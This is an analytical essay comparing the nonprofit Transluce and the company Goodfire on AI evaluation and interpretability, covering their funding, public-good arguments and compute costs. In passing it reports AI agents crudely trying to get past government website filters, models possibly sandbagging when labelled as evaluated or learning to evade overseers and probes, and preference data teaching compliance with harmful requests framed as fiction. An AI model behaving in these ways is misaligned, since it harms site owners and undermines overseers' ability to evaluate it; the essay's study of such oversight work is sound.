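Docent analyses what agents write and do, not their activations, so it is a tool for evaluating behaviour rather than for interpretability. Transluce's research has also moved towards evaluating behaviour. Judging by the titles on its published research list, six of its ten research reports from 2024 and 2025 were mainly about model internals, compared with one of the 16 items from January to early November 2026. That one was a report on using activation-to-text methods with trillion-parameter models. Even if the five incident investigations are excluded, only one of the remaining 11 items was mainly about internals.

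In November 2026, Transluce announced a project that also concerns behaviour. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to transcripts and models' unedited reasoning text, but the announcement does not mention access to activations. Behavioural methods have a practical advantage for outsiders because they also work on closed models.

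Transluce still plans to study model internals, as one source of evidence among several. Its July 2026 plan describes an overseer that turns a question about a model into a short program that runs an experiment. To look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the program would give the model similar tasks with and without a label saying that it was being evaluated, and check whether the label made its answers worse. Other programs would read the model's activations, or measure the effect of altering them or retraining the model.

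This change limits any comparison with Goodfire. A fair comparison would look at both organizations' research on model internals and account for the money and staff time each put into it. The number of organizations using Docent is not evidence of whether donors can sustain interpretability research. Transluce published only one interpretability report in 2026, but it may have preferred other work, so the low count does not show that a nonprofit cannot do such research.

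The founders' argument is also incomplete as a case for funding interpretability, because it supports public tools for overseeing AI whatever method they use. Someone could accept all of it and still conclude that donors should pay for behavioural tests and leave the study of activations to others.

### Objections

Donors have agendas too. Transluce reports in its independence policy that 38% of its 2025 revenue came from personal donations by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it examines. The policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. This rule protects findings better than the choice of topics, since donors can give to whichever organization already shares their interests. Open methods help outsiders notice biased tests but can't show them which tests went unfunded.

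Another worry is that open tools help developers at least as much as their critics. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists the later stages of training models among Docent's uses, and developers have far more transcripts and computing power than any critic. Transluce's founders would count much of this help as success, because they wanted developers' internal assessments to improve. They have a weaker answer to the concern that developers will game public tests. A reader of their founding letter warned that developers would optimise for any metric they were given, whereas an evaluator who ran the test as a service would at least know how many attempts each developer had made.

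Investigator agents help somewhat because they can write new prompts for every test, so a developer would know the method but not the questions. The developer could still run the same investigator privately and train its model to pass. The model might then learn to evade the overseer, as with training against probes. However, a commenter on *Oversight Assistants* pointed out that an overseer kept only for audits would be less valuable. Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a deceptive model. Transluce has little control over how developers use its tools once they are open source, whereas Goodfire can set terms for its customers.

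Nonprofits also get weaker signals about whether their tools are useful. A company soon notices when customers stop paying. Donors seldom use the tools they fund, and users lose little by trying a free tool that does not help them. Transluce acknowledged a similar problem in its appeal, where it said that failure would probably look like moderate success, with tools that people use but that do not fundamentally change how they understand AI.

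Earned revenue supplies part of the missing signal, and Steinhardt says that working with many users on many problems has made Docent's analyses cheaper and better. But if Transluce takes its direction from paying customers, it may end up working on ordinary problems that the market already covers. Steinhardt has proposed testing whether people who have used an oversight tool can accurately answer questions about the AI system they were studying, a measure that depends on neither sales nor donations. This would test Docent more directly than counting the organizations that have used it.

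## The case that nonprofits do work the market neglects

If customers would pay for everything Transluce does, its donors would be subsidising work that investors could have funded. If donations pay only for useful work that has no buyer, donors avoid this, and Transluce and Goodfire need not race each other. Whether this division makes sense depends on how much valuable work lacks a buyer and whether any of it is interpretability.

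### Why useful work can lack a buyer

Suppose a tool for finding faults in AI models costs $2.4 million to build and almost nothing to copy. Two hundred companies would each gain $6,000 from using it, and 1,800 university groups, charities and small firms would each gain $1,000. Together they would gain $3 million, so the tool is worth building, but no single user would spend $2.4 million to gain at most $6,000.

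A start-up could build the tool and sell access. If it charged $6,000, only the 200 companies would buy, bringing in $1.2 million. If it charged $1,000, everyone would buy, bringing in $2 million. No single price would cover the $2.4 million cost. A donor who paid that amount and gave the tool away would create benefits worth $600,000 more than the donation.

The start-up might still succeed by charging companies more than charities, much as Goodfire plans to do with Silico. Software sellers often price this way, so a tool worth only a little to each user may still have a market.

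A published finding is much harder to sell. If an organization tries to sell the news that a popular chatbot encourages delusions, the first buyer can tell everyone else. Each potential buyer therefore does best to wait for someone else to pay, and clever pricing does not solve this problem.

Buyers also cannot easily judge the quality of an audit. A customer who pays for a model to stop inventing facts can check whether it has stopped. But a report that finds no deception looks much the same whether the model is honest or the auditor did not look hard enough. If a careful audit costs $500,000 and a superficial one costs $50,000, buyers who cannot tell them apart have little reason to pay for the careful one. A developer buying an audit of its own model may even prefer the superficial one.

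A nonprofit has somewhat less reason to cut corners, because nobody is allowed to keep the savings as profit. But it would face much the same pressure as a company if it depended on developers' fees. The quality argument therefore supports auditors whose income does not depend on the developer, and a government or an insurer could also pay them.

### Who pays for the work now

| Work | Who pays | Free to the public? |
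|---|---|---|
| Transluce's incident investigations | Mostly donors, with help from volunteers and outside researchers | Yes |
| Transluce's mental health evaluation | Mostly donors, while developers supplied data and access | Yes |
| Transluce's evaluations of harmful manipulation | The EU's AI Office | Unclear |
| Transluce's Docent | Donors and some customers | Yes, in its public version |
| Goodfire's Silico and customer projects | Customers and investors | No |
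| Goodfire's published research | Investors | Yes |

The incident investigations fit the argument best. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched records from two public web services for requests that AI agents had sent through them. On one day in June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website and tried, crudely and unsuccessfully, to get past its filters. They were apparently trying to answer a question from a public benchmark about school counsellors. The researchers found similar failed attempts against Canada's national archives, but no sign that agents had obtained private information. They told the US department about the attempt and released the data. Canada said it had no indication of a breach, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research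 firm says* (2026).

This work had no obvious customer. The agencies could not have commissioned a study of activity they did not know about, and the developer responsible is unlikely to have wanted to publicise it. But donors did not pay for all the labor. Three of the five items in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* come from its volunteer blog, and staff of Corridor, a security start-up, and AIUC, which insures AI agents, co-wrote the government report.

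Investigators without legal powers also struggle to establish whose agents were responsible. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to any developer. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called for a regulator that could compel developers to hand over evidence. In it, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared OpenAI limiting an investigation to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash inquiry. A government may therefore be better placed than a nonprofit to do some of this neglected work.

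The mental health evaluation took far more resources. In August 2026, Transluce published results for 77 model variants from eight developers. The organization created 157 simulated users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and generated over 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

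The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but some would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so the comparison may not match what their users experienced. For newer models, three developers gave Transluce special access to compare the API with their consumer apps. Apart from showing banners that pointed to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer than the API.

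Any of the eight developers could have paid for a private test of its own models, but those that score badly would rather not fund a public comparison of all eight. Transluce reported in November 2026 that it had carried out no paid evaluations, so the developers that gave it access did not pay for this comparison. Transluce released the conversations and scores for others to use.

Transluce's record on child safety is much thinner. In its fundraising appeal, Transluce listed child safety among several public concerns that would together receive 15% of the money it raised. Judging by their titles, none of the 29 items on its research list is a study of child safety. The subject may well be neglected, but so far the evidence shows only that Transluce hopes to fund work on it.

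### A government as the customer

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, now buys work that has little private demand. Transluce's job advertisement *Research Engineer* describes Transluce as the Office's main evaluation developer for "harmful manipulation risks". In another advertisement, Transluce lists building these evaluations among its government contracts. This is compatible with its statement about paid evaluations if Transluce distinguishes building a test for a regulator from carrying one out.

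According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the Office planned to spend €9.08 million on technical help, divided into six lots. One lot covers harmful manipulation, and others cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Divided equally, that would be about €1.5 million per lot, though the lots may differ in size and several organizations can share one. Transluce's share does not seem to be public.

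Other nonprofits have won parts of the same tender. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI leads the group working for three years on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and is a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to provoke manipulative behaviour. SecureBio, a member of FAR.AI's group, had already won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

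Governments commonly use taxes to pay for public goods, so these contracts support the claim that private buyers leave a gap, but they also weaken the case that donors must fill it. Donors still have a role where a government has not yet noticed a problem, or where it buys a test and keeps the results confidential.

None of this work is mainly interpretability. The incident reports rely on web records, and the mental health evaluation scores conversations. Transluce has released some interpretability tools that fit the public-good argument, such as its neuron descriptions, which people had downloaded more than 12,000 times by the time of its appeal. But Goodfire provides the clearest example of interpretability research depending on a free public resource.

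### How Goodfire used a nonprofit's open data

Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a Seattle nonprofit, publishes the training data, recipes and checkpoints for its Olmo models as well as their finished parameters. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Goodfire used this material to find which training examples had taught models bad behaviour.

Developers usually train a chatbot first to imitate example answers. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization, makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 pairs, far too many for anyone to read carefully.

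Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from Dolci before training it. They ran the answers through Llama 3.1 8B, which had already learned from Ai2's example answers, and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active. They grouped related features into concepts, such as refusing a request, and grouped pairs whose answers involved similar concepts. For each group of pairs and each concept, they calculated

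Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it)

Here u measures how much more the concept appears in a pair's preferred answer than in its rejected one. Subtracting the average outside the group removes patterns common to the whole dataset, which can arise because preferred answers tend to be longer. A large positive Δ means the group teaches the concept unusually strongly, and a large negative Δ means the group discourages the concept. The researchers kept only results that pointed in the same direction in both halves of the data.

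The researchers then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A version of the method that predicted changes for particular kinds of request explained less, 58%, partly because one kind of request often made up only about 0.1% of the data. These were fairly easy tests, since the researchers took the requests from Dolci and used the same features to make the predictions and measure the changes.

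Separate safety benchmarks confirmed the most important prediction, that preference training would make the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Some of the preference pairs responsible presented a dangerous request as fiction and favored an answer that complied over one that refused. The method also found problems that nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs that taught the model to praise nonsensical physics theories, and others that taught it to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

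Repairing the behaviour was harder than predicting it. The most successful method changed the reward r that the model receives for an answer to

r′ = r − λs

where s is the strength of an unwanted concept in the answer and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tested several methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two of them Ai2's and two of them Meta's. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also making the models refuse harmless ones, and it kept much of the improvement in general ability. The team also tried to fix four problems confined to particular kinds of request, and only one improvement, a reduction in invented web links, was statistically reliable.

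An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, gives clearer numbers for one fault. Ai2's older OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers used activations to rank 378,000 preference pairs by how strongly they seemed to teach this behavior, then changed the data and retrained the model.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
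|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on the highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing once the researchers had built the probe. Asking a language model to judge the pairs cost $500 and worked less well when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. They measured the reductions on only 120 requests of one type, so the percentages do not apply to harmful requests in general.

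In September 2026, Ai2 published its own account of the newer study, in which Leon Bergen, one of the study's main authors, said that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its models, but the design of the research supports Bergen's point. Researchers need the model from just before preference training to measure what that training changed, and they need the individual preference pairs to trace the change. A finished open-weight model includes neither. Goodfire could have paid for its own dataset or used a customer's, but outsiders would then have found the result much harder to check.

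Other researchers can use Ai2's release without leaving less for Goodfire. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to trace a model's social reasoning to its training documents. Some of these projects also help assess Goodfire's results. *Where do LLM values come from* agrees with Goodfire's finding, reporting that preference training made Olmo 3 7B less safe after earlier stages had made it safer. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing examples from Ai2's earlier-stage training data often failed to remove a behaviour, with refusal as the main exception. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found almost no explicit brand recommendations in the 260,000 preference pairs, though preference training still shifted which products the model chose. Goodfire's success with harmful requests may therefore not extend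 to habits that can't be traced to a specific set of examples.

Goodfire published the paper and a free tool for exploring Dolci. It is also building the method into Silico, which it sells, and an open release normally gives Ai2 no claim on the proceeds. A company would have had little reason to pay for Dolci and then give it to its competitors. But companies do give away some expensive things, and two of the four models in this study were Meta's.

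### What companies already sell or give away

Start-ups sell products that overlap with Docent. LangChain's LangSmith records the steps an AI agent takes and can group the records by usage or type of failure. Braintrust and Arize sell similar tools, and Patronus AI's Percival searches agents' records for common errors. Their typical customer wants to improve its own product, whereas much of Docent's use has been to check benchmarks and models. The tasks are similar enough that these companies could add most of Docent's features if evaluators became a large market. Docent's users have included Bridgewater Associates and several frontier developers, which can afford to pay. Donors who subsidise their use may only be taking business from a start-up, while a subsidy for a university group is more likely to produce analysis that would not otherwise happen.

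Enterprises and insurers are also creating demand for evaluations. Irregular, a security company, supplies test environments to several customers, as its *Addressing Recent Incidents* shows. Transluce lists insurers and enterprises among those it helps to address AI risks. An insurer is a promising buyer because it loses money when a superficial audit misses a serious fault, and so has reason to learn which auditors are careful.

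Companies also release research that anyone can use. Goodfire publishes fundamental work, including a May 2026 study of how a network does arithmetic. Companies even work on mental health, which seems like a natural subject for donors. About three weeks after Transluce published its evaluation, OpenAI released an open benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). Spring Health (2026), a mental health company, maintains an open-source safety evaluation called VERA-MH and invited public comments on a new part covering harm from other people.

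Publishing free research can attract staff and customers and make a company's main product more trusted. These benefits can lead companies to produce good public tests, but companies choose what to test and may avoid their own weak spots.

### What could become profitable

Transcript analysis is already profitable enough to attract several start-ups, and debugging training data could become profitable too, since Goodfire is adding it to Silico. Mental health testing could become a regular business if lawsuits or insurance premiums make failures expensive, because developers would then want every new model tested before release. Manipulation testing could also become a business if regulators require developers to hire outside evaluators. Website owners might pay to detect badly behaved agents.

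Profitable testing would not necessarily replace public testing, since developers could keep their results private and a website owner who buys protection learns little about attacks on other sites. Public comparisons of rival developers, investigations that cover many victims, and fully open training data are likely to need funding from donors or governments for longer. Of these, open training data matters most to interpretability, and Ai2, not Transluce, is its main supplier among the organizations discussed here.

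## How much money each side has and where it comes from

Open training data and public comparisons of AI developers may depend on donors for years, so the amount donors can give matters. Goodfire has raised $207 million from investors in three announced rounds. Transluce's most recent published fundraising target was $11 million for one year. Goodfire's total is about 19 times Transluce's target, but their yearly budgets probably differ by much less.

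### Goodfire's three rounds

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Announced valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | None |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | None |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital | $1.25 billion |

Menlo had joined Goodfire's seed round before it led the Series A, and B Capital had joined the Series A before it led the Series B. Existing investors know a company well, but they also gain on paper when a new round raises the price of their shares, so a valuation they agreed among themselves would be weak evidence of what Goodfire is worth. The press release that Venture Capital Access Online published also names new investors in the Series B, including DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Their participation is somewhat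 better evidence because they had no earlier stake that would gain from a higher price.

Anthropic took part in the Series A, but Goodfire did not name it among the participants in the Series B. That list ends with "others", so Anthropic may have invested again without being named. Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* puts Goodfire's total funding at $209 million, $2 million more than the sum of the three rounds. A small early investment that Goodfire never announced would explain the difference. Goodfire does not seem to have announced a round since February, though The Information reported that OpenAI was interested in buying the company.

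Goodfire's plans for the money changed between rounds. In April 2025, it intended to spend the Series A on research and on Ember, then its main product. Ten months later it was raising money for the model design environment that became Silico, and for partnerships in AI agents and life sciences. Investors had bought shares in the company as a whole, so Goodfire could drop a product without asking them to approve a new budget. A charity with a grant tied to Ember might have had to ask its donor first.

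Goodfire also earns money from customers but does not publish its sales, so its total income and the rate at which it spends its investors' money are unknown.

### Transluce's accounts

Transluce's finances are easier to examine because it is a charity. It gives its registered name as Clarity AI Research Inc., and its first tax return covers the seven months from May 29 to December 31, 2024. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, lists revenue of $6.91 million and expenses of $1.70 million. Donations made up $6.87 million of the revenue, and interest made up most of the rest. Transluce had seven employees and earned nothing from selling services.

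Pay and benefits made up 47% of Transluce's spending in 2024, and information technology made up 28%. At the end of the year, Transluce had about $5.2 million in cash and savings, with no donor restrictions on its use. That money would have lasted almost 22 months at the 2024 rate of spending, or less if Transluce kept hiring.

The public version of the return omits donors' names, but the size of some gifts can be inferred from it. US charities have to show that they have broad public support, and in that calculation they subtract the part of each private gift that exceeds 2% of their total support. Gifts from governments and publicly supported charities are exempt from this subtraction. For Transluce, the 2% limit was about $138,100, and it subtracted $161,900. These add up to $300,000, so almost certainly one private donor gave exactly that amount and no other private donor exceeded the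 limit.

If the remaining $6.57 million had all come from private gifts under the limit, it would have taken at least 48 donors. Most of it more likely came through publicly supported charities, such as the sponsors of donor-advised funds, which are accounts that wealthy people use to direct their giving. The tax return therefore cannot show whether Transluce depended on two rich people or thirty.

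Transluce's tax return for 2025 does not seem to be public yet. Charities can extend their filing deadline to the middle of the following November, and the tax authority then takes time to release the returns. Transluce publishes a breakdown of its 2025 revenue that leaves out the total but shows that 38% came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Transluce's fundraising appeal gives $11 million as its target "for this year", nearly four times what Transluce would have spent in a full year at its 2024 rate. The year was probably 2025, since the first comments on the appeal date from about December 2025, but an appeal so late in the year may also have been meant to pay for work in 2026. Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of the target through Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Transluce has not published how much it raised in total.

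Transluce planned to put 60% of the money into its existing research, to pay for more engineers, an infrastructure team and ten times as much computing power. Evaluations of new models and of risks such as manipulation would get 15%, and governance and new research directions would get 10% each. The remaining 5% was for overhead, compared with the 30% of spending that went to management and fundraising in 2024. The lower share is plausible because new organizations have unusual legal and administrative costs, and extra research money doesn't require a second set of managers. But the 5% is a planned share of this money, not Transluce's actual overhead rate.

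Transluce's earned revenue grew from zero in 2024 to the roughly 20% of funding reported in the appeal. None of the 2025 revenue came directly from AI developers. Government contracts, such as the one with the EU's AI Office, are a likely source of the earned revenue, but Transluce has not published a breakdown. If the 20% also refers to 2025, developers' employees and paying customers together supplied about 58% of that year's revenue, and other donors and minor income supplied the remaining 42% or so.

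A dollar of earned revenue pays for less public research than a dollar of unrestricted donations. If a government pays $2 million for an evaluation that costs $1.8 million to build, only $200,000 is left for public research. The price therefore matters a lot, and other nonprofits have policies on it. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI commits to charging for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that donors do not subsidise them. Similarly, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, says in *Funders* that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profit mainly on its public research.

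### How large the gap is

Goodfire raised a total of $207 million from investors over a year and a half and has already spent some of it. The rest has to last until Goodfire raises more, makes a profit or finds a buyer. Transluce sought $11 million for one year and would expect to ask for a similar amount or more the next year.

Comparing what each could spend in a year requires guessing how long the Series B will last. Start-ups often plan for a round to last about two years, but a cautious company could stretch it to four.

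| Basis of comparison | Goodfire | Transluce | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised in 2024 | $7 million | $6.9 million | 1 |
| All announced rounds against one year's target | $207 million | $11 million | 19 |
| Series B spread over two years | $75 million a year | $11 million a year | 7 |
| Series B spread over four years | $37.5 million a year | $11 million a year | 3 |

Goodfire probably has between three and seven times as much to spend each year as Transluce, not counting Goodfire's sales revenue. This assumes Transluce met its fundraising target. If Transluce raised only $6 million, the ratio over two years would be about 12. The gap in money for interpretability alone may be wider because Transluce now does mostly behavioural research, although Goodfire also has to pay for sales, product engineering and biology.

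In 2024 the two organizations raised almost exactly the same amount. Donors were willing to give a new laboratory with well-known founders about as much as investors put into Goodfire's seed round. Goodfire then raised another $200 million over the next 14 months. Investors can justify much larger sums once they think a company might be worth billions because, unlike donors, they share in the gain.

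### What donors can provide

Some recent grants are comparable in size to venture rounds. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support. That is twice Transluce's yearly target and three times Goodfire's seed round, but 15% of Goodfire's Series B. Coefficient Giving's previous large grant to Epoch AI, in April 2025, was $8.5 million. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

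The two large grants show that a nonprofit can now get about as much from one donor in one decision as a start-up gets in a substantial Series A. But Epoch AI does not do interpretability research, and neither grant shows that a donor would spend as much on that field. Nobody seems to publish a total for donations to interpretability. Coefficient Giving has supported interpretability as part of a wider program. In early 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million of technical AI safety grants, and interpretability was one of many eligible subjects.

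Funders expect much more money to come. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has predicted that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants, cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. If a thousandth of Berger's figure went to interpretability, that would be $40 million a year. This would fund nearly four organizations with Transluce's target budget, or slightly more than one with Goodfire's yearly budget, assuming Goodfire's Series B lasts four years.

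These are projections of what rich people intend to give. Stan reported in September that Berger's projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, but employees usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares, so it is too early to judge the projection by donations. Some gifts came before the listing, and Anthropic's employees alone gave 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

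OpenAI was still raising money privately in the autumn. It had cut its target by $10 billion during a sell-off in AI stocks, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. Its employees' wealth may therefore reach charities later, and there may be less of it.

Expectations of future giving are already affecting grants. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. It called the increase a one-off surge and said the main reason was growing expectations of future giving. EA Funds wants a similar surge for AI. It argues that the field will soon have more money than its organizations can spend well, so donors should help found new ones now.

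If that is right, Transluce is in a good position because it already has staff, a product and government contracts. A new interpretability laboratory would have a harder time. EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund began with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, averaging about $42,000. They totaled just under $35 million, slightly less than Redwood's one grant. A grant of this size can pay for a pilot project, but it would take more than 70 grants of $150,000 to meet Transluce's target for a year. Soon after the pilot, a founder would need money from one of the few larger donors.

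Some donors to interpretability nonprofits also invest in interpretability companies. Eric Schmidt bought shares in Goodfire's Series B, and Transluce's *Our Purpose* thanks Schmidt Sciences for its support. Schmidt Sciences is a charity he launched with Wendy Schmidt, and AI is one of its main areas of work. Neither the amount he invested nor the amount the charity gave is public.

### How each kind of funding can fail

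A venture-backed company can do useful research and still run out of money. Goodfire's next investors will want a valuation above its last one, $1.25 billion, and they will look at sales. If they valued the company at ten times yearly revenue, Goodfire would need $125 million a year just to justify its last valuation. At Silico's price of $1,000 a month per seat, that is more than 10,000 seats. Goodfire could instead sell 125 projects a year at $1 million each, but it would need many more researchers to staff them. Investors often pay higher multiples for fast-growing companies, so the revenue it needs may be lower.

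If growth falls short, Goodfire could accept a lower valuation, cut its staff or sell itself. Long-term research with no customer would be an obvious cut. A sale might protect investors better than employees, because venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which are repaid first. On the usual terms, investors could take all the proceeds of a sale at $207 million, and employees with ordinary shares would get nothing. OpenAI's interest makes a sale at such a low price look unlikely for now. It also shows that a buyer may value Goodfire's staff and methods far more than its current sales, which would make the revenue calculation less important.

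Charities do not need to keep growing, but they can fail to raise enough money to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to raise $6 million in December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser reached 57% of its goal. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and one fund added $1.6 million in matching donations. MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising more money. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, more than five times what the 350 donors had given together.

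MIRI ended the year well, but it could not have planned on doing so. A nonprofit that relies on a few large gifts has to decide whom to hire before it knows whether the gifts will arrive. A company with $150 million in the bank can plan for the next two years. A donor can give a nonprofit much the same security by promising several years of support or making a large unrestricted grant.

Large grants make a charity more dependent on whoever gives them. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the money whose amount is stated, $47.8 million out of $50.1 million. These figures leave out smaller gifts and Epoch AI's income from contracts, but its other listed donors together could not replace Coefficient Giving if that funder changed its priorities. Moskovitz is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, through the foundation he runs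 with his wife, Cari Tuna, so the large gifts to Epoch AI, Redwood and MIRI come mostly from one fortune. For the largest nonprofits, this dependence is a bigger worry than donor fatigue, because losing one major donor could outweigh the continued support of hundreds of smaller ones.

Transluce seems to depend less on any single donor, because it earns revenue and also receives gifts from employees of two companies. But those employees' wealth depends heavily on AI share prices, and Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Similarly, donors with crypto wealth gave generously to MIRI in boom years, and MIRI suspects that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 reduced their giving.

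Transluce has a policy against holding equity in AI developers. This protects its existing funds if AI stocks crash, but not its future donations. Epoch AI, by contrast, keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks because it expects them to rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. If AI stocks crash, its reserves could shrink just as donors become poorer.

A crash in AI share prices would also hurt Goodfire, because investors would probably pay less for its next round and customers might spend less on AI. A funder who supports both a company and a charity, hoping that one will do well when the other struggles, would therefore get less protection than expected. Government contracts are Transluce's income source least tied to AI share prices, and longer commitments from donors whose wealth lies outside AI would also protect it.

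## Computing power, salaries and hiring

Goodfire's larger budget is an advantage only if interpretability research needs the money. A first look inside a very large open-weight model costs little, probably about $5,000 of computing. Training large new models can cost more than a million dollars, and both Goodfire and Transluce plan to train models. Staff are the other big expense. At its advertised salaries, Transluce's 20 people would cost about $7 million a year.

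### What makes the research expensive

Before anyone can study a model, it has to fit in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do its arithmetic. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), from researchers at Northeastern University and two German universities, puts the memory needed for a model with 530 billion parameters at about a terabyte (TB), more than the GPUs in a single server then had. Developers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which is how Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fits a trillion parameters on eight GPUs. It uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so running it takes much less computing power than its size suggests.

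Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. Kimi K2 Thinking passes each token through 61 layers, and each layer produces a list of 7,168 numbers. At two bytes a number, one token yields

61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 874,496 bytes ≈ 0.87 MB

A token's activations take up roughly 200,000 times as much space as the token itself. Activations for a billion tokens would fill about 870 TB. Storing them would cost around $17,500 a month at $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage.

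Researchers then have to train auxiliary networks on the activations. A sparse autoencoder with a million features for one layer of this model would have about 14 billion parameters, since each feature needs two lists of 7,168 numbers. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so three billion tokens would require 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 180 hours on one GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Each additional layer needs its own autoencoder.

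The features come without names, so researchers use another model to read example passages and label each feature. At 2,000 tokens per feature, labelling a million features means processing two billion tokens, which would cost $2,000 at $1 per million tokens or $20,000 at $10. Testing the labels on new passages costs extra. Using a strong model to judge text can easily become the largest expense, which Goodfire largely avoided in its hallucination research by using probes.

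### How Goodfire harvested a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published on 25 February 2026, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking in one night. Goodfire saved activations from a single layer for three billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed files took up about 33 TB, compared with the 43 TB they would have needed uncompressed, by the arithmetic above.

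The difficulty was speed. Simple research code runs the model and saves each list of numbers as it appears. At 100 tokens a second, three billion tokens would take almost a year. Companies that serve chatbots use much faster programs called inference servers, but these merge many users' texts into one batch and cut long texts into pieces, so the activations come out jumbled. Goodfire modified an open-source inference server, SGLang, in three main ways:

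1. It used the server only to read finished texts. A model can process all the tokens of a finished text together, whereas it has to write new text one token at a time.
2. Each of the eight GPUs does part of the calculation in every layer. Goodfire copied the activations just after the GPUs had combined their results, which avoided saving fragments or duplicates.
3. The GPUs put each copy in a spare area of their own memory and carried on working. Separate processes moved the copies to the server's main memory, sorted them by text and position, compressed them and wrote them to disk.

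One server with eight GPUs then handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten servers could finish the job in six hours. According to Goodfire, a more naive approach would have taken the same hardware closer to a week.

Goodfire does not give the cost or the type of GPU, but the cost can be estimated from the throughput. Processing three billion tokens at 14,000 a second takes about 60 server-hours, or 480 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $1,400. A week on the same 80 GPUs would cost about $40,000. The table adds the other expenses of a first analysis, using the same assumed prices.

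| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on 3 billion tokens | 480 GPU-hours | $1,400 |
| Storing one layer, compressed | 33 TB | $660 a month |
| Training one autoencoder with a million features | 180 GPU-hours | $540 |
| Labelling those features once with a cheap model | 2 billion tokens | $2,000 |
| Storing all 61 layers, compressed | about 2,000 TB | $40,000 a month |

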